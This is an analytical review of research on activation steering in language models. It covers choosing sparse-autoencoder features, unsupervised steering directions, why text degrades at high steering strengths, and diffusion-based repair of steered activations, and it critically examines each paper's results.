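| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

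From these figures, the gains over the output score are 41%, 37% and 13%, an average of 30%. The abstract gives 52.52%, which doesn't follow from them. Part of the gain may also come from how the features were selected. Wang and colleagues divided the ranked features into tiers, tested steering with each tier and kept the best one for each SAE, which favours tiers that scored well by chance.

They conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the best features, with τ at −0.07. But this τ relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, not to the steering score afterwards. If interpretable SAEs start with higher steering scores and every SAE gains the same percentage, τ for the gain is zero, yet the interpretable SAEs still score higher. The evidence supports a weak overall link, but it doesn't show that the link vanishes after selection.

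### SAE-TS: aiming for an effect

The methods so far pick an existing feature and steer along its decoder vector. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, instead look for the vector that makes a chosen feature more active in the text the model then writes. The two vectors can be quite different. One feature in Gemma 2 2B fires on the month in dates such as "1st of January", but steering with it makes the model write the digits of years. Steering with another feature, which fires on "say", makes a "hello" feature more active.

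Their method, SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS), works as follows:

1. Take 50,000 decoder vectors from a larger SAE as trial steering vectors. Scale each one so that it raises the model's cross-entropy loss by 0.5.
2. Generate text with each vector, run the text back through the unsteered model, and record the average change y in every SAE feature relative to unsteered text.
3. Fit a linear function that predicts these changes from the steering vector x, rescaled to length one: ŷ = xM + b.
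4. For a target feature j, take column Mⱼ of M, which is the direction with the largest predicted effect on that feature, and compute

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The last step rescales s to length one. The term b holds the changes that the function predicts regardless of the vector, so subtracting Mb is meant to counteract side effects common to steering in general.

The formula doesn't explicitly hold the other features constant. Chalnev and colleagues tried a version that did, using the pseudoinverse of M, but its average score was only a third as high. They think the scaling in step 1 already partly penalizes directions that change other features. A direction that disturbs many features reaches the loss limit at a smaller scale, so its measured effect on any one feature is smaller.

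Chalnev and colleagues compared SAE-TS with a contrastive vector and a plain SAE feature on nine topics. The models generated 256 continuations of "I think" at each steering strength, each 32 tokens long. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text met the goal and how coherent it was, and the researchers converted both average ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied them. The table gives the highest product at any strength, for some topics and on average over all nine.

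| Model and topic | Contrastive vector | SAE feature | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, London | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.538 |
| 2B, weddings | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.543 |
| 2B, Christianity | 0.349 | 0.090 | 0.330 |
| 2B, average | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.360 |
| 9B, Christianity | 0.316 | 0.155 | 0.277 |
| 9B, love | 0.337 | 0.116 | 0.271 |
| 9B, average | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.338 |

SAE-TS was best on seven of the nine topics on the 2B model. On the 9B model its lead shrank, and the contrastive vector beat it on four topics. Steering with a plain SAE feature was the weakest method on average on both models.

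Like AxBench's combined score, the product of the behaviour and coherence scores doesn't show the balance between effect and quality. Behaviour of 0.9 with coherence of 0.6 gives the same product as 0.6 with 0.9. The usable range of steering strengths also varied by topic. As strength increased, the behaviour score for London kept rising to over 0.9, but for weddings it peaked at about 0.75 and then fell. Far above the best strength, the London vector produced text about little except fashion shows and art exhibitions.

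Part of the lead may come from the subtracted term. Steering with −Mb alone first raised coherence from 0.64 to 0.72, then lowered it. Chalnev and colleagues noticed that this also filled the text with proper nouns, which the judge may have mistaken for coherence. Subtracting the same term from the contrastive vector would have shown how much of the lead comes from that term.

SAE-TS can only target features that the SAE contains. The SAE for the 9B model had no feature specific to London, so the researchers combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

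### Matching features to Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the machine-written feature descriptions with labels from people. Users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For every post from 11 of the site's forums, the researchers computed the share of tokens on which each feature fires. If this share exceeds a threshold, the feature counts as predicting the tag.

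They score each match between a feature and a tag by

F = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

where TP counts posts that have the tag and activate the feature, FP posts that activate it without having the tag, and FN tagged posts that don't activate it. The weight w adjusts for how common the tag is. With their settings, a tag on 1% of posts has w ≈ 10, so one false positive costs as much as ten missed posts. This favours features that fire often only in posts mainly about the topic.

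They kept tags with at least 50 posts and features with an output score above 0.001, then took the 50 best matches. They steered Gemma 2 9B by clamping each feature at 20 values from 100 to 575.

This brought SAE steering close to AxBench's LoRA but not to prompting. The LoRA averaged about 0.6 on this model, and the features scored about as well on several of the forums. Sometimes the model still answered the question and added the steered concept. With an "alcohol" feature clamped, it correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then advised the reader to drink responsibly. In other cases the concept replaced the answer, as when a "China" feature led the model to answer a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing.

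The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's own concepts. Many of those are narrow and oddly worded, while the tags are mostly simple topics. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the old descriptions, which suggests that the tags are easier. Nobody has trained a LoRA on the tags, and its score might improve too.

The usual task, as in AxBench, is to find a feature for a given concept, and using labels to choose that feature did not help there. Jørgensen and Hansen instead start with all the features and all the tags and keep the pairs that match best. Their result shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but not that it has one for whatever a user wants.

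But easier topics probably don't explain everything. On the concept rating alone, the gap between features and prompting mostly closed, although both used the same tags. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their old descriptions, even without the output-score filter. That filter helped only modestly, as it did for Arad and colleagues, who gained 0.08 and 0.03 at the same threshold.

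Jørgensen and Hansen also write that AxBench used one steering coefficient for all features, whereas they chose one for each pair. Their account of AxBench seems to be mistaken, since AxBench describes choosing the coefficient separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's choice was still less noisy, because it drew on 15 instructions at a time instead of 5.

The judge may have rated some steered outputs too low. It gave a concept rating of 0 to a biography of Walt Disney as a bird, generated with an ornithology feature, and to Spanish text generated with a "Spain" feature. But Jørgensen and Hansen failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same approach, so the positive result may not extend beyond Gemma.

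### Choosing several features at once

Liu and colleagues found that steering stopped improving, and sometimes got worse, when they simply added more top-ranked features. Their method instead adds features similar to the leading ones, called neighbours, and gives more weight to neighbours whose decoder vectors are more similar to those of the leading features.

The gains are usually small, with little loss of fluency. The largest gain was in making Llama 2 7B less toxic, where adding neighbours to features ranked by mean difference raised the success rate from 80.8% to 85.3% and fluency stayed at about 3.8. On Gemma 3 12B, the method improved 11 of 12 combinations of ranking and task. For sentiment with the mean-difference ranking, success rose from 60.8% to 63.6% and fluency fell from 4.07 to 4.05.

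The relevance of the neighbours depends on the quality of the first ranking. One of the top five features for toxicity was about medical test results, and its nearest neighbours were about punctuation and the names of notable people.

Morise's DESSIRT chooses features by their predicted effect on the whole SAE code. Suppose that a feature fires with probability p in the target texts and q in the texts to be changed. The difference for that feature is

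H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 bits if the probabilities are equal, 0.53 bits if they are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 bit if they are 1 and 0. DESSIRT uses the SAE's encoder to estimate how a push along one decoder vector would change the firing of all the other features. It then repeatedly adds the feature that most reduces the total difference. A separate limit excludes features that would move the activations too far from general text.

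In the question task described earlier, success rates varied widely by question type, which the averages don't show. At layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, DESSIRT produced questions about scope 92.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for SDCV and 25.5% for prompting. Average scores for fluency and format were similar, at 4.95 out of 5 for DESSIRT and 4.97 for each of the other two methods. For questions about criteria, prompting succeeded 97.5% of the time and DESSIRT 80%.

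In a second experiment, on resisting jailbreaks, a simpler version of DESSIRT had the highest scores for harmlessness (4.86 out of 5) and fluency (4.99). Only four of its ten most influential features had an obvious connection to safety or refusal. The others fired on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", so a person choosing features by description would probably have missed them.

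Morise relied heavily on labels, using 10,000 to 16,000 texts for each question type, about a hundred times as many as AxBench provides for a concept.

### Directions without an SAE

An SAE takes a large amount of text to train, but there are simpler ways to find directions. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, have a model answer one prompt 30 times with some randomness. They average the second-to-last layer's activations over each answer and apply PCA to the 30 averages. The first two components are the directions in which the model's answers vary most. They then steer by +0.6 and −0.6 along each component, and Llama 3 8B names the difference between the two resulting texts in one word, such as "formality".

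Eight annotators named the style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts, as a test of whether these directions matter to people. On Qwen3.5 4B, 72.8% of the discovered directions matched one of the requests. The matching was lenient, so "snarkiness" could count as "sarcasm". Under the same rule, applying PCA to embeddings of the answers instead of to the model's activations reached only 38.4%. On DeepSeek 7B, the activation-based method reached 35.3%, mainly because the answers varied more in format than in style.

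The steered text stayed coherent up to a strength of about 0.75 and could become repetitive or ungrammatical beyond that. Mallavarapu and Gu did not systematically test how much control the directions give. In preliminary trials, contrastive vectors steered more strongly.

*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) uses the model's own next-word probabilities in place of labels. For gender, the method compares the probabilities of feminine and masculine words after each prompt, then averages the prompts' activations, weighting each by the difference. A prompt with a difference of 0.8 counts four times as much as one with 0.2. The prompts don't need labels, but someone still has to choose the words that represent the concept.

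Researchers can also train a vector without labels by optimizing it to change the model's later activations as much as possible, and then look at what it does.

### Where labels come back in

Unsupervised methods find directions without labels. To use a direction, someone still has to name it, choose it from among the others and set its strength, and each of these steps can involve labels or judgements.

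| Method | Source of the name | Basis for the choice | Basis for the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature in AxBench | language model | description | judged outputs |
| Arad and colleagues | language model | description and output score | judged outputs |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | users' tags | tags and output score | judged outputs |
| SAE-TS | feature description | researchers' selection | judged outputs |
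| Mallavarapu and Gu | language model | variation among answers | researchers' tests of coherence |

Choosing the steering strength for an SAE feature can require more rated outputs than a supervised vector requires labelled examples. Jørgensen and Hansen rated 400 outputs per feature, 20 at each of 20 strengths, while AxBench's difference in means uses 144 labelled examples. Supervised vectors also need a search for the right strength, but in AxBench that search used only 70 outputs per concept. An SAE finds directions without labels, but this saves few labels for a single behaviour, since Yang and colleagues found that difference in means gets much of its effect from just a few examples. An SAE's advantage is greater when someone wants to explore many directions before deciding what to steer.

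## Why text degrades as steering gets stronger

A high enough coefficient makes the text worse, wherever the steering vector comes from. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to explain this. It tracks how a model's leaning towards the target and its ability to give a valid answer change with the coefficient, fits equations to the curves, and attributes the damage to activations leaving the region that later layers can process. The curves are fairly convincing, but they could have other causes.

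### Three interventions in one form

Many parts of a transformer multiply their input h by a weight matrix W and add a list of numbers b. Xu and colleagues point out that three ways of controlling a model all add something to the result, Wh + b:

| Intervention | Addition to the output |
|---|---|
| Steering vector | αv |
| LoRA | αBAh, where A and B are two small trained matrices |
| Local fine-tuning | α(ΔWh + Δb), where ΔW and Δb are the trained changes to W and b |

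LoRA and fine-tuning normally use α = 1, but a user can raise α, lower it or make it negative after training, as with a steering vector.

Unlike the other two methods, whose additions depend on h, a vector still adds the same numbers to every activation. For example, the vector (1, 0) adds 1 to the first entry of both (2, 5) and (0, 5). If BA keeps the first entry of an activation and sets the second to zero, LoRA adds (2, 0) to (2, 5) and nothing to (0, 5), so it can learn to leave some inputs unchanged.

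### Preference and utility log-odds

Xu and colleagues start from a request and two answers to it, a positive one that shows the target and a negative one that doesn't. For a request to review a restaurant, these might be a glowing review and a scathing one. The loss of an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, written Lₚ for the positive answer and Lₙ for the negative one. They assume that each probability is a product of two independent parts:

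P(positive answer) = P(valid) × P(target)

P(negative answer) = P(valid) × (1 − P(target))

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(valid), and adding the two lines gives P(valid) itself. As log-odds, the two quantities are

preference = Lₙ − Lₚ

utility = log [(e^−Lₚ + e^−Lₙ) / (1 − e^−Lₚ − e^−Lₙ)]

Suppose the losses are 2 for the positive answer and 4 for the negative one, so their probabilities are 13.5% and 1.8%. Preference is 2 and utility is about −1.71. Steering then raises the losses to 3 and 7, so the probabilities fall to 5.0% and 0.1%. Preference rises to 4 and utility falls to about −2.93. The preference for the target is now stronger, although both valid answers have become less likely.

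The formula works less well for long answers because the loss is a sum over tokens. A 100-token answer with an average loss of 1.5 per token has a total loss of 150. If the other answer is even less likely, utility is about −150, however good the model's writing is. Xu and colleagues offer the option of dividing the loss by the number of tokens when the two answers differ in length, but do not specify which datasets they used it for. After division, e^−L is no longer the probability of the answer, so the two terms can add up to more than 1. For example, if both answers have an average loss of 0.5, each term is 0.61, their sum is 1.21, and the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number.

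Without division, utility depends almost entirely on the more likely answer. Suppose the unsteered model has losses of 100 for the positive answer and 60 for the negative one, and steering changes both to 80. Preference rises from −40 to 0, while utility falls from −60 to about −79. The model may only have moved from one good answer towards another, even though the fall in utility looks like severe damage. On AxBench, an unsteered model almost always prefers the ordinary answer, so some of the loss of utility comes from the way it is measured.

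The independence assumption is really a definition, since any two probabilities that add up to less than 1 can be split this way. It rules out cases where one answer is less valid than the other. Such cases are common on AxBench, as with the definition of fixed assets that brings in biochemistry.

The larger weakness is that P(valid) covers only two texts. A model could write a different good restaurant review every time and still have very low utility. P(valid) can also miss the repetitive loops that strong steering often causes, because the model processes prepared answers and never has to continue its own mistakes. The measure is closer to perplexity on two reference texts than to a judge's rating of coherence.

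### The shape of the curves

Xu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 and Qwen2.5 7B at layer 14. Their three datasets covered classification of psychopathic tendencies, open questions about power-seeking, and ten AxBench concepts. They used two losses, plain language modelling and RePS, to train steering vectors, LoRA and locally fine-tuned weights, and they also tested difference in means.

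The curves had much the same shape in every case. Preference rose almost linearly at small coefficients, then flattened. Utility peaked near a coefficient of zero, fell on both sides and eventually levelled off. LoRA and local fine-tuning produced the same pattern, so the loss of utility can't come only from shifting every activation by the same amount.

Trained vectors and difference-in-means vectors also showed this pattern, so training did not remove the loss of utility. It is harder to tell whether training made the loss smaller for the same gain, because Xu and colleagues plot gain and utility against the coefficient rather than against each other, and coefficients aren't comparable between vectors of different lengths.

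### The activation-manifold account

Their explanation has four premises:

1. Ordinary inputs produce activations on or near a limited region of activation space, the activation manifold.
2. The later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from this region. A validity function runs from 1, for activations they handle well, down to 0.
3. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, which leaves the region as the push grows in either direction.
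4. The push changes preference directly, but it is roughly perpendicular to whatever direction carries utility. Utility therefore changes only because validity falls.

The first premise is plausible, and the earlier example of bell curves over numbers fits the third, since the straight path there cut across a curved one. But Xu and colleagues do not measure how far any activation is from the manifold. They choose a formula for average validity instead:

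D(α) = (1 + (α − a)² / c)^−k

Here a is the coefficient at which the line meets the manifold, c sets how far a push can go before validity drops much, and k sets how fast it drops after that. Positive and negative coefficients each have their own a, c and k. The equations they fit are

preference = (sα + r)D(α) + b

utility = r′D(α) + b′

where s measures how well the push lines up with the preference direction, and r, r′, b and b′ are constants.

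With a = 0, c = 4, k = 1, s = 2 and r = b = 0, raising the coefficient α from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 lowers validity from 0.80 to 0.50, 0.20 and 0.06. Preference rises from 1.6 to 2.0, then falls to 1.6 and 0.9, because beyond α = 2 validity falls faster than the push grows.

Xu and colleagues measure the fit by R², which is 1 if the equation matches the data perfectly, 0 if it does no better than a flat line at the average, and negative if it does worse. They also fitted the equations on training examples and used them unchanged to predict the curves on test examples. Each cell below gives the R² of the fit and then of the prediction, both averaged over the three datasets.

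| Method | Gemma: preference | Gemma: utility | Qwen: preference | Qwen: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.98, 0.53 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.97, 0.87 | 0.98, 0.78 |
| Vector, language modelling | 0.96, 0.85 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.77 | 0.99, 0.98 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.97, 0.84 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.88 | 0.99, 0.98 |
| LoRA, language modelling | 0.96, 0.45 | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.52 | 0.99, 0.98 |
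| Local fine-tuning, language modelling | 0.98, −0.81 | 0.98, 0.86 | 0.99, −3.79 | 0.99, −1.14 |

For vectors, predictions of utility held up very well on new examples, and predictions of preference held up moderately well. The low 0.53 for difference in means comes from the psychopathy data, where R² was −0.14. The vector had little effect there, so there was little change to predict. For local fine-tuning, some predictions were far worse than simply predicting the average, with an R² of −12.03 in one case.

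The close fit is weak evidence about the cause, because the preference equation has nine adjustable parameters and the utility equation has eight, more than enough to fit a smooth curve with one or two bends. Some of these parameters also let the equations fit results that might otherwise count against the explanation. For example, utility sometimes rose slightly when the coefficient moved away from zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that the unsteered activation was slightly off the manifold in those cases, and the parameter a lets the equation match this. It is equally plausible that the fourth premise is wrong and the steering vector itself has a small component that helps or harms utility.

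If the account is right, preference and utility should also share one validity function, because they depend on the same distance from the same region, but the equations allow each to have its own. A much harder test would be to fit D to the utility curve alone and use it to predict where the preference curve starts to bend.

### SPLIT

Xu and colleagues used their analysis to design a training loss called SPLIT:

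L = λₚLₚ + λₙLₙ + γ max(0, θ − (Lₙ − Lₚ))

The first two terms train the steered model to assign high probability to both answers, which is meant to protect utility. The last term adds a penalty until preference reaches the margin θ. For example, with losses of 2 and 4 and a margin of 5, the penalty is 3γ.

Collecting terms gives the negative answer's loss a weight of λₙ − γ below the margin. If γ is larger than λₙ, training makes the negative answer less likely until the margin is reached, then makes both answers more likely. If γ is smaller, training never makes the negative answer less likely.

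The table gives the results for steering vectors. Accuracy is for the psychopathy task, power-seeking is a judge's rating out of 4, and AxBench is the combined score out of 2.

| Model and vector | Accuracy | Power-seeking | AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no steering | 50% | 1.87 | 0.495 |
| Gemma, difference in means | 53% | 2.95 | 1.055 |
| Gemma, language modelling | 97% | 3.30 | 1.449 |
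| Gemma, RePS | 98% | 3.61 | 1.555 |
| Gemma, SPLIT | 99% | 3.62 | 1.648 |
| Qwen, no steering | 50% | 2.24 | 0.471 |
| Qwen, difference in means | 55% | 3.17 | 0.995 |
| Qwen, language modelling | 97% | 3.58 | 1.580 |
| Qwen, RePS | 88% | 3.63 | 1.641 |
| Qwen, SPLIT | 98% | 3.65 | 1.650 |

All the trained vectors did much better than difference in means. SPLIT's lead over RePS is much less certain. The AxBench test had only eight requests for each of the ten concepts, so SPLIT's lead on Qwen totals less than one point across 80 outputs. With LoRA and local fine-tuning on Gemma, RePS had a slightly higher combined score than SPLIT, although Xu and colleagues write that SPLIT consistently scores higher. Only the AxBench score reflects text quality.

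These scores are also much higher than in the standard AxBench test, where a RePS vector scored 0.892 at the same layer of the same model. Xu and colleagues used different concepts and a different judge, and they took their test requests from AxBench's training data, where the requests suit the concept better.

SPLIT is a sensible loss, but we can infer little about the activation manifold from its success. The formula contains neither the validity function nor any measure of distance. One could arrive at it without the idea of a manifold, by adding a language-modelling term for each answer to a preference loss.

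### The same curves without a manifold

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives similar curves from a very simple model with no manifold. Each context has its own activation, a matrix turns the activation into a score for every token, and after training, the predicted probabilities match the data exactly. In this model, steering with difference in means multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. M is the token's average log-probability after positive contexts minus its average after negative ones.

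Suppose the next word can be "fine", "happy" or "ecstatic", with M equal to 0, 1 and 2.

| α | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |

Moderate steering toward happiness produces varied, happier text, but strong steering makes the model output the most extreme happy word nearly every time, even over other happy words. This resembles the collapses into one repeated word seen in practice, and it can happen even when every activation is valid.

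Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that steering in either direction raises the model's loss on its training text, in proportion to α² when α is small. Like utility, loss is therefore best at α = 0. However, any change to a perfect predictor makes its predictions worse, and higher loss on ordinary text, like higher perplexity, doesn't necessarily mean worse writing.

Normalisation can explain why the curves flatten in real transformers. Before each part of a layer processes an activation, a normalisation step rescales it to a standard size. Suppose two prompts have activations (1, 2) and (−3, 5), and we add 100 times the vector (1, 0) to each. The results, (101, 2) and (97, 5), become about (1.00, 0.02) and (1.00, 0.05) when rescaled to length one, so the difference between the prompts almost disappears. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if the vector is added at every position,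 the model's output depends only on the vector and the sign of its coefficient once the coefficient is large enough. Preference and utility must therefore level off, usually at different values for positive and negative coefficients.

The equation of Xu and colleagues fits this less naturally. For any k above ½, preference returns to the same value b at both extremes, and it can settle at two different levels only when k is exactly ½.

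Experiments on eleven models, from a few million to several billion parameters, mostly agreed with the theory. On a million tokens of web text, the loss was lowest when the steering strength was near zero, rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, and then levelled off. The share of outputs with the target concept usually followed an S-shaped curve, except where the most likely token became a punctuation mark.

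The two accounts overlap at extreme strengths, since an activation that is almost entirely v is far from ordinary ones. They differ more at the moderate strengths people use. If the manifold account is right, moving a steered activation back towards the ordinary region should repair the text without undoing the steering. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried this with a diffusion model in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* and got more fluent text at the same concept strength, which is better evidence for the manifold account than any curve fit.

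### Directions that carry other features

Text may also degrade because the vector points partly towards a topic or writing style, as difference-in-means vectors can on AxBench. Stronger steering then adds more of that topic or style, and the answer drifts off the subject even if every activation stays valid.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tests how a skewed mix of topics in the examples affects a steering vector. The researchers built vectors for ten AxBench concepts twice, once from examples with a natural mix of topics and once from the same number of examples with about 90% from a single group of topics. Their plain vector was the average activation for the target concept minus the average over all concepts. With the skewed examples, it pointed largely towards the overrepresented topic group, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, and its AxBench score fell from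 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583.

So an unwanted component can do a lot of damage, and removing it repairs the damage. The experiment doesn't show how large such components are in ordinary training data, where nobody has planted one. Because the score combines text quality with how well the concept is expressed, it also doesn't show which of the two got worse.

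Even a small component of a steering vector may have a large effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* reports that removing a few especially sensitive directions from CAA vectors typically shortened the vectors by less than 3% and hardly changed where they pointed, but reduced the curvature of the behavioural loss along the vector by a median factor of four. Steering along the sensitive directions alone reversed the intended behaviour in 53% to 100% of cases. These figures describe effects on behaviour, not on text quality.

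Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to measure the side effects on all other features at once. They call the expected squared change along those features collateral damage, and estimate it by

(h′ − h)ᵀ Σ (h′ − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. If ordinary activations have a mean square of 9 in the first entry and 1 in the second, a push of (1, 0) costs 9 and a push of (0, 1) costs 1. On Qwen2.5 14B, this measure had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. That proves little by itself, because stronger steering increases the measure and lowers accuracy whatever the cause.

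Under the formula, a push does more damage along directions in which ordinary activations vary a lot, because many features share those directions. The manifold account, in its simplest form, implies the opposite, because an activation can move furthest in those directions and still look ordinary. Nguyen and colleagues report that choosing the push with the least collateral damage steered more successfully than an otherwise similar rotation that ignores Σ, and that it preserved benchmark performance. This result favours the entanglement account, though a manifold account that allows for curvature might make the same prediction.

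### Inputs that need different strengths

A fixed coefficient might also be too strong for some inputs and too weak for others. Suppose four prompts produce good text until they collapse suddenly, at coefficients of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The share of good outputs falls steadily from 100% to zero, although no single prompt deteriorates gradually. A smooth average curve like those of Xu and colleagues could therefore come from sudden collapses at different coefficients.

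Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, using difference in means at 45 strengths and linear probes at 18. A judge labelled each of the 1.4 million outputs as understeered, successful or oversteered. Some concepts went from understeered to oversteered almost at once, while others had a wide range of usable strengths. Prompts also mattered, but less, so choosing a strength for each concept already avoids much of the understeering and oversteering.

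Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first few tokens. Whether the change in an activation still pointed along the steering vector in later layers was more informative than how far steering had moved the activation. This fits poorly with the idea that distance alone degrades the text, but they measured distance from the unsteered activation, not from the manifold.

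Using the classifier to search for a coefficient for each prompt succeeded far more often than reusing the best coefficient from training prompts. Some of the gain comes from extra attempts, because a search counts as a success if any coefficient tested works.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the coefficient depend on the activation, as Heyman and Vandeputte did, but kept the direction v fixed during training:

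h′ = h + (w·h + w₀)v

They trained w and w₀ separately for each layer on about ten example answers per task, and compared the result with a single tuned coefficient. One of their models, Llama 3.1 70B, is much larger than most in this field. With difference-in-means vectors, average accuracy over eleven tasks rose from 74.6% to 87.2% on the 70B model, but only from 75.9% to 77.5% on the 8B version.

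The gains depended heavily on the task when averaged over the four models with another kind of probe. They were 34 points for step-by-step mathematics, 22 for translation and 1.5 for positive sentiment, while an overly complex writing style lost 5 points. Much of the evidence that steering harms text comes from sentiment and style, where a fixed coefficient did about as well.

Better-matched strength probably doesn't explain all of the gain either. Random directions reached 72% on Qwen2.5 7B with trained coefficients but only 32% with a fixed one, so training the coefficients can make a model perform some tasks even when the vector is unrelated to them. A simpler adaptive method, which only learned when to steer, did no better overall than a fixed coefficient.

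## Methods that protect text quality during steering

A smaller steering coefficient protects text quality but also weakens the target behaviour. A method is more useful if it preserves more quality for the same effect on behaviour. Researchers have tried repairing activations after steering, steering only the tokens that need it, steering a random subset of tokens, and steering during fine-tuning instead of during generation. All the tests below used open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

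### Repairing a steered activation

Luo and colleagues use a diffusion model, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), to move steered activations back towards ordinary ones. Diffusion models, best known from image generators, learn to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise a little at a time. Here the data are one billion activations, recorded at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B while it read web text. Training needs no labels. For each activation a, the program draws random noise ε and a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

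z = (1 − t)a + tε

The network is trained to predict ε − a, the direction from the activation to the noise, given z and t. Moving in small steps against the predicted direction turns noise into an activation.

The repair starts this process from a steered activation instead of from pure noise:

1. Add the steering vector as usual, giving h + αv.
2. Rescale every entry by the mean and standard deviation it has on ordinary text.
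3. Mix the result with an equal amount of noise, which corresponds to t = 0.5.
4. Run the network repeatedly while t falls from 0.5 to 0.
5. Undo the rescaling and pass the activation to the next layer.

The starting value of t sets how strong the repair is. Starting at 0 would change nothing, and starting at 1 would produce a random ordinary activation unrelated to the prompt or the steering.

A simple case shows how the repair can remove damage and keep the steering. Suppose that, after the rescaling, ordinary activations along some direction follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With a perfect network and t = 0.5, the repair multiplies any displacement along that direction by σ/√(σ² + 1), apart from random noise. A displacement of 4 becomes 3.8 if σ is 3, but only 0.4 if σ is 0.1. The repair therefore keeps most of a push along directions in which ordinary activations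 vary a lot, and removes most of it along directions in which they hardly vary. The collateral-damage formula of Nguyen and colleagues implies that pushes along high-variance directions do the most harm, so a successful repair is some evidence against their explanation.

Luo and colleagues compared trade-off curves with and without the repair in three tests:

- Sentiment: they steered Llama 3.1 8B with difference in means on 1,000 neutral openings. A classifier scored the sentiment, and the unsteered model's probabilities served as the measure of fluency.
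- SAE features: they steered with 500 randomly chosen features on five requests each. A judge scored the match with the feature's description and the fluency, both from 0 to 2.
- Personas: they steered the instruction-tuned version of the model towards being evil, sycophantic or hallucinating, with 200 answers per persona. A judge scored the trait and the fluency from 0 to 100.

In all three tests, the repaired text showed more of the target at the same fluency, so the repair improves the trade-off between the two. The vectors came from labelled examples in two tests and from a sparse autoencoder in the third, which suggests the repair does not depend on how the vector was made.

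The printed samples show that the text can still be poor with the repair. For the evil persona, Luo and colleagues compare answers at a coefficient of 2 without the repair and 3 with it, because both settings scored 34 out of 100 for fluency. In a sentiment sample, the plain vector repeated "I was a very good student", while the repaired version began a story about a girl born with a disability, which was fluent but not very positive. When the model was asked to solve a cubic equation while steered towards names and dates, it listed multiple-choice options without the repair and made up a history of the equation with it. It did not solve the equation in either case. The curves don't show these failures because none of the three tests scored relevance.

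### What the repair shows and what it costs

These curves support the manifold account. So do results from the 1-billion-parameter Llama, for which Luo and colleagues trained GLPs of 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters. The better a GLP modelled ordinary activations, the higher the steered text scored on concept and fluency, at least for added vectors as long as a typical activation or longer.

The repair both shortens the push and changes its direction, but Luo and colleagues compare it only with the unrepaired vector. A simpler correction, such as restoring the activation's original length, might have achieved part of the gain.

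The repair also disturbs unsteered activations. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, passing ordinary activations through the noising and denoising steps raised the language-modelling loss by 0.051, or about 5% in perplexity. Replacing them with an SAE's reconstruction raised it by 0.198, or about 22% in perplexity. On the instruction-tuned version, the increases in loss were 0.086 and 0.222, respectively. The increase from SAE reconstruction matters for methods like SAE-SSV that pass on the decoded activation, but not for methods that only add a decoder vector to the original activation. The increase GLP itself causes is probably one reason it helped most with strong steering, where there is more damage to repair.

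The network does not yet perfectly model ordinary activations either. Luo and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spread of two sets of points. For Llama 3.1 8B, GLP's samples were 5.9 from real activations, compared with 6.9 for SAE reconstructions and 2.6 for a second set of real activations.

Luo and colleagues don't report how much the repair slows generation. The GLP for Llama 3.1 8B has 3.4 billion parameters, and the published algorithm runs it 19 times for every steered token. We estimate that this takes roughly eight times as much computation as Llama itself needs for a token. Each GLP took less than six days to train on a single data-centre processor. A user needs a new GLP for each model family and usually for each layer, though the one trained on the base model also worked on the instruction-tuned version.

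Shi and colleagues turned a similar network into a steering method. Their network receives a description such as "Be helpful" along with the activation. To steer, it moves an activation partway back to noise using a description of the current behaviour, then forward again using a description of the desired behaviour. The method has no steering vector and can't repair vectors produced by other methods. It is also heavily supervised, with about 270,000 source examples paired with descriptions.

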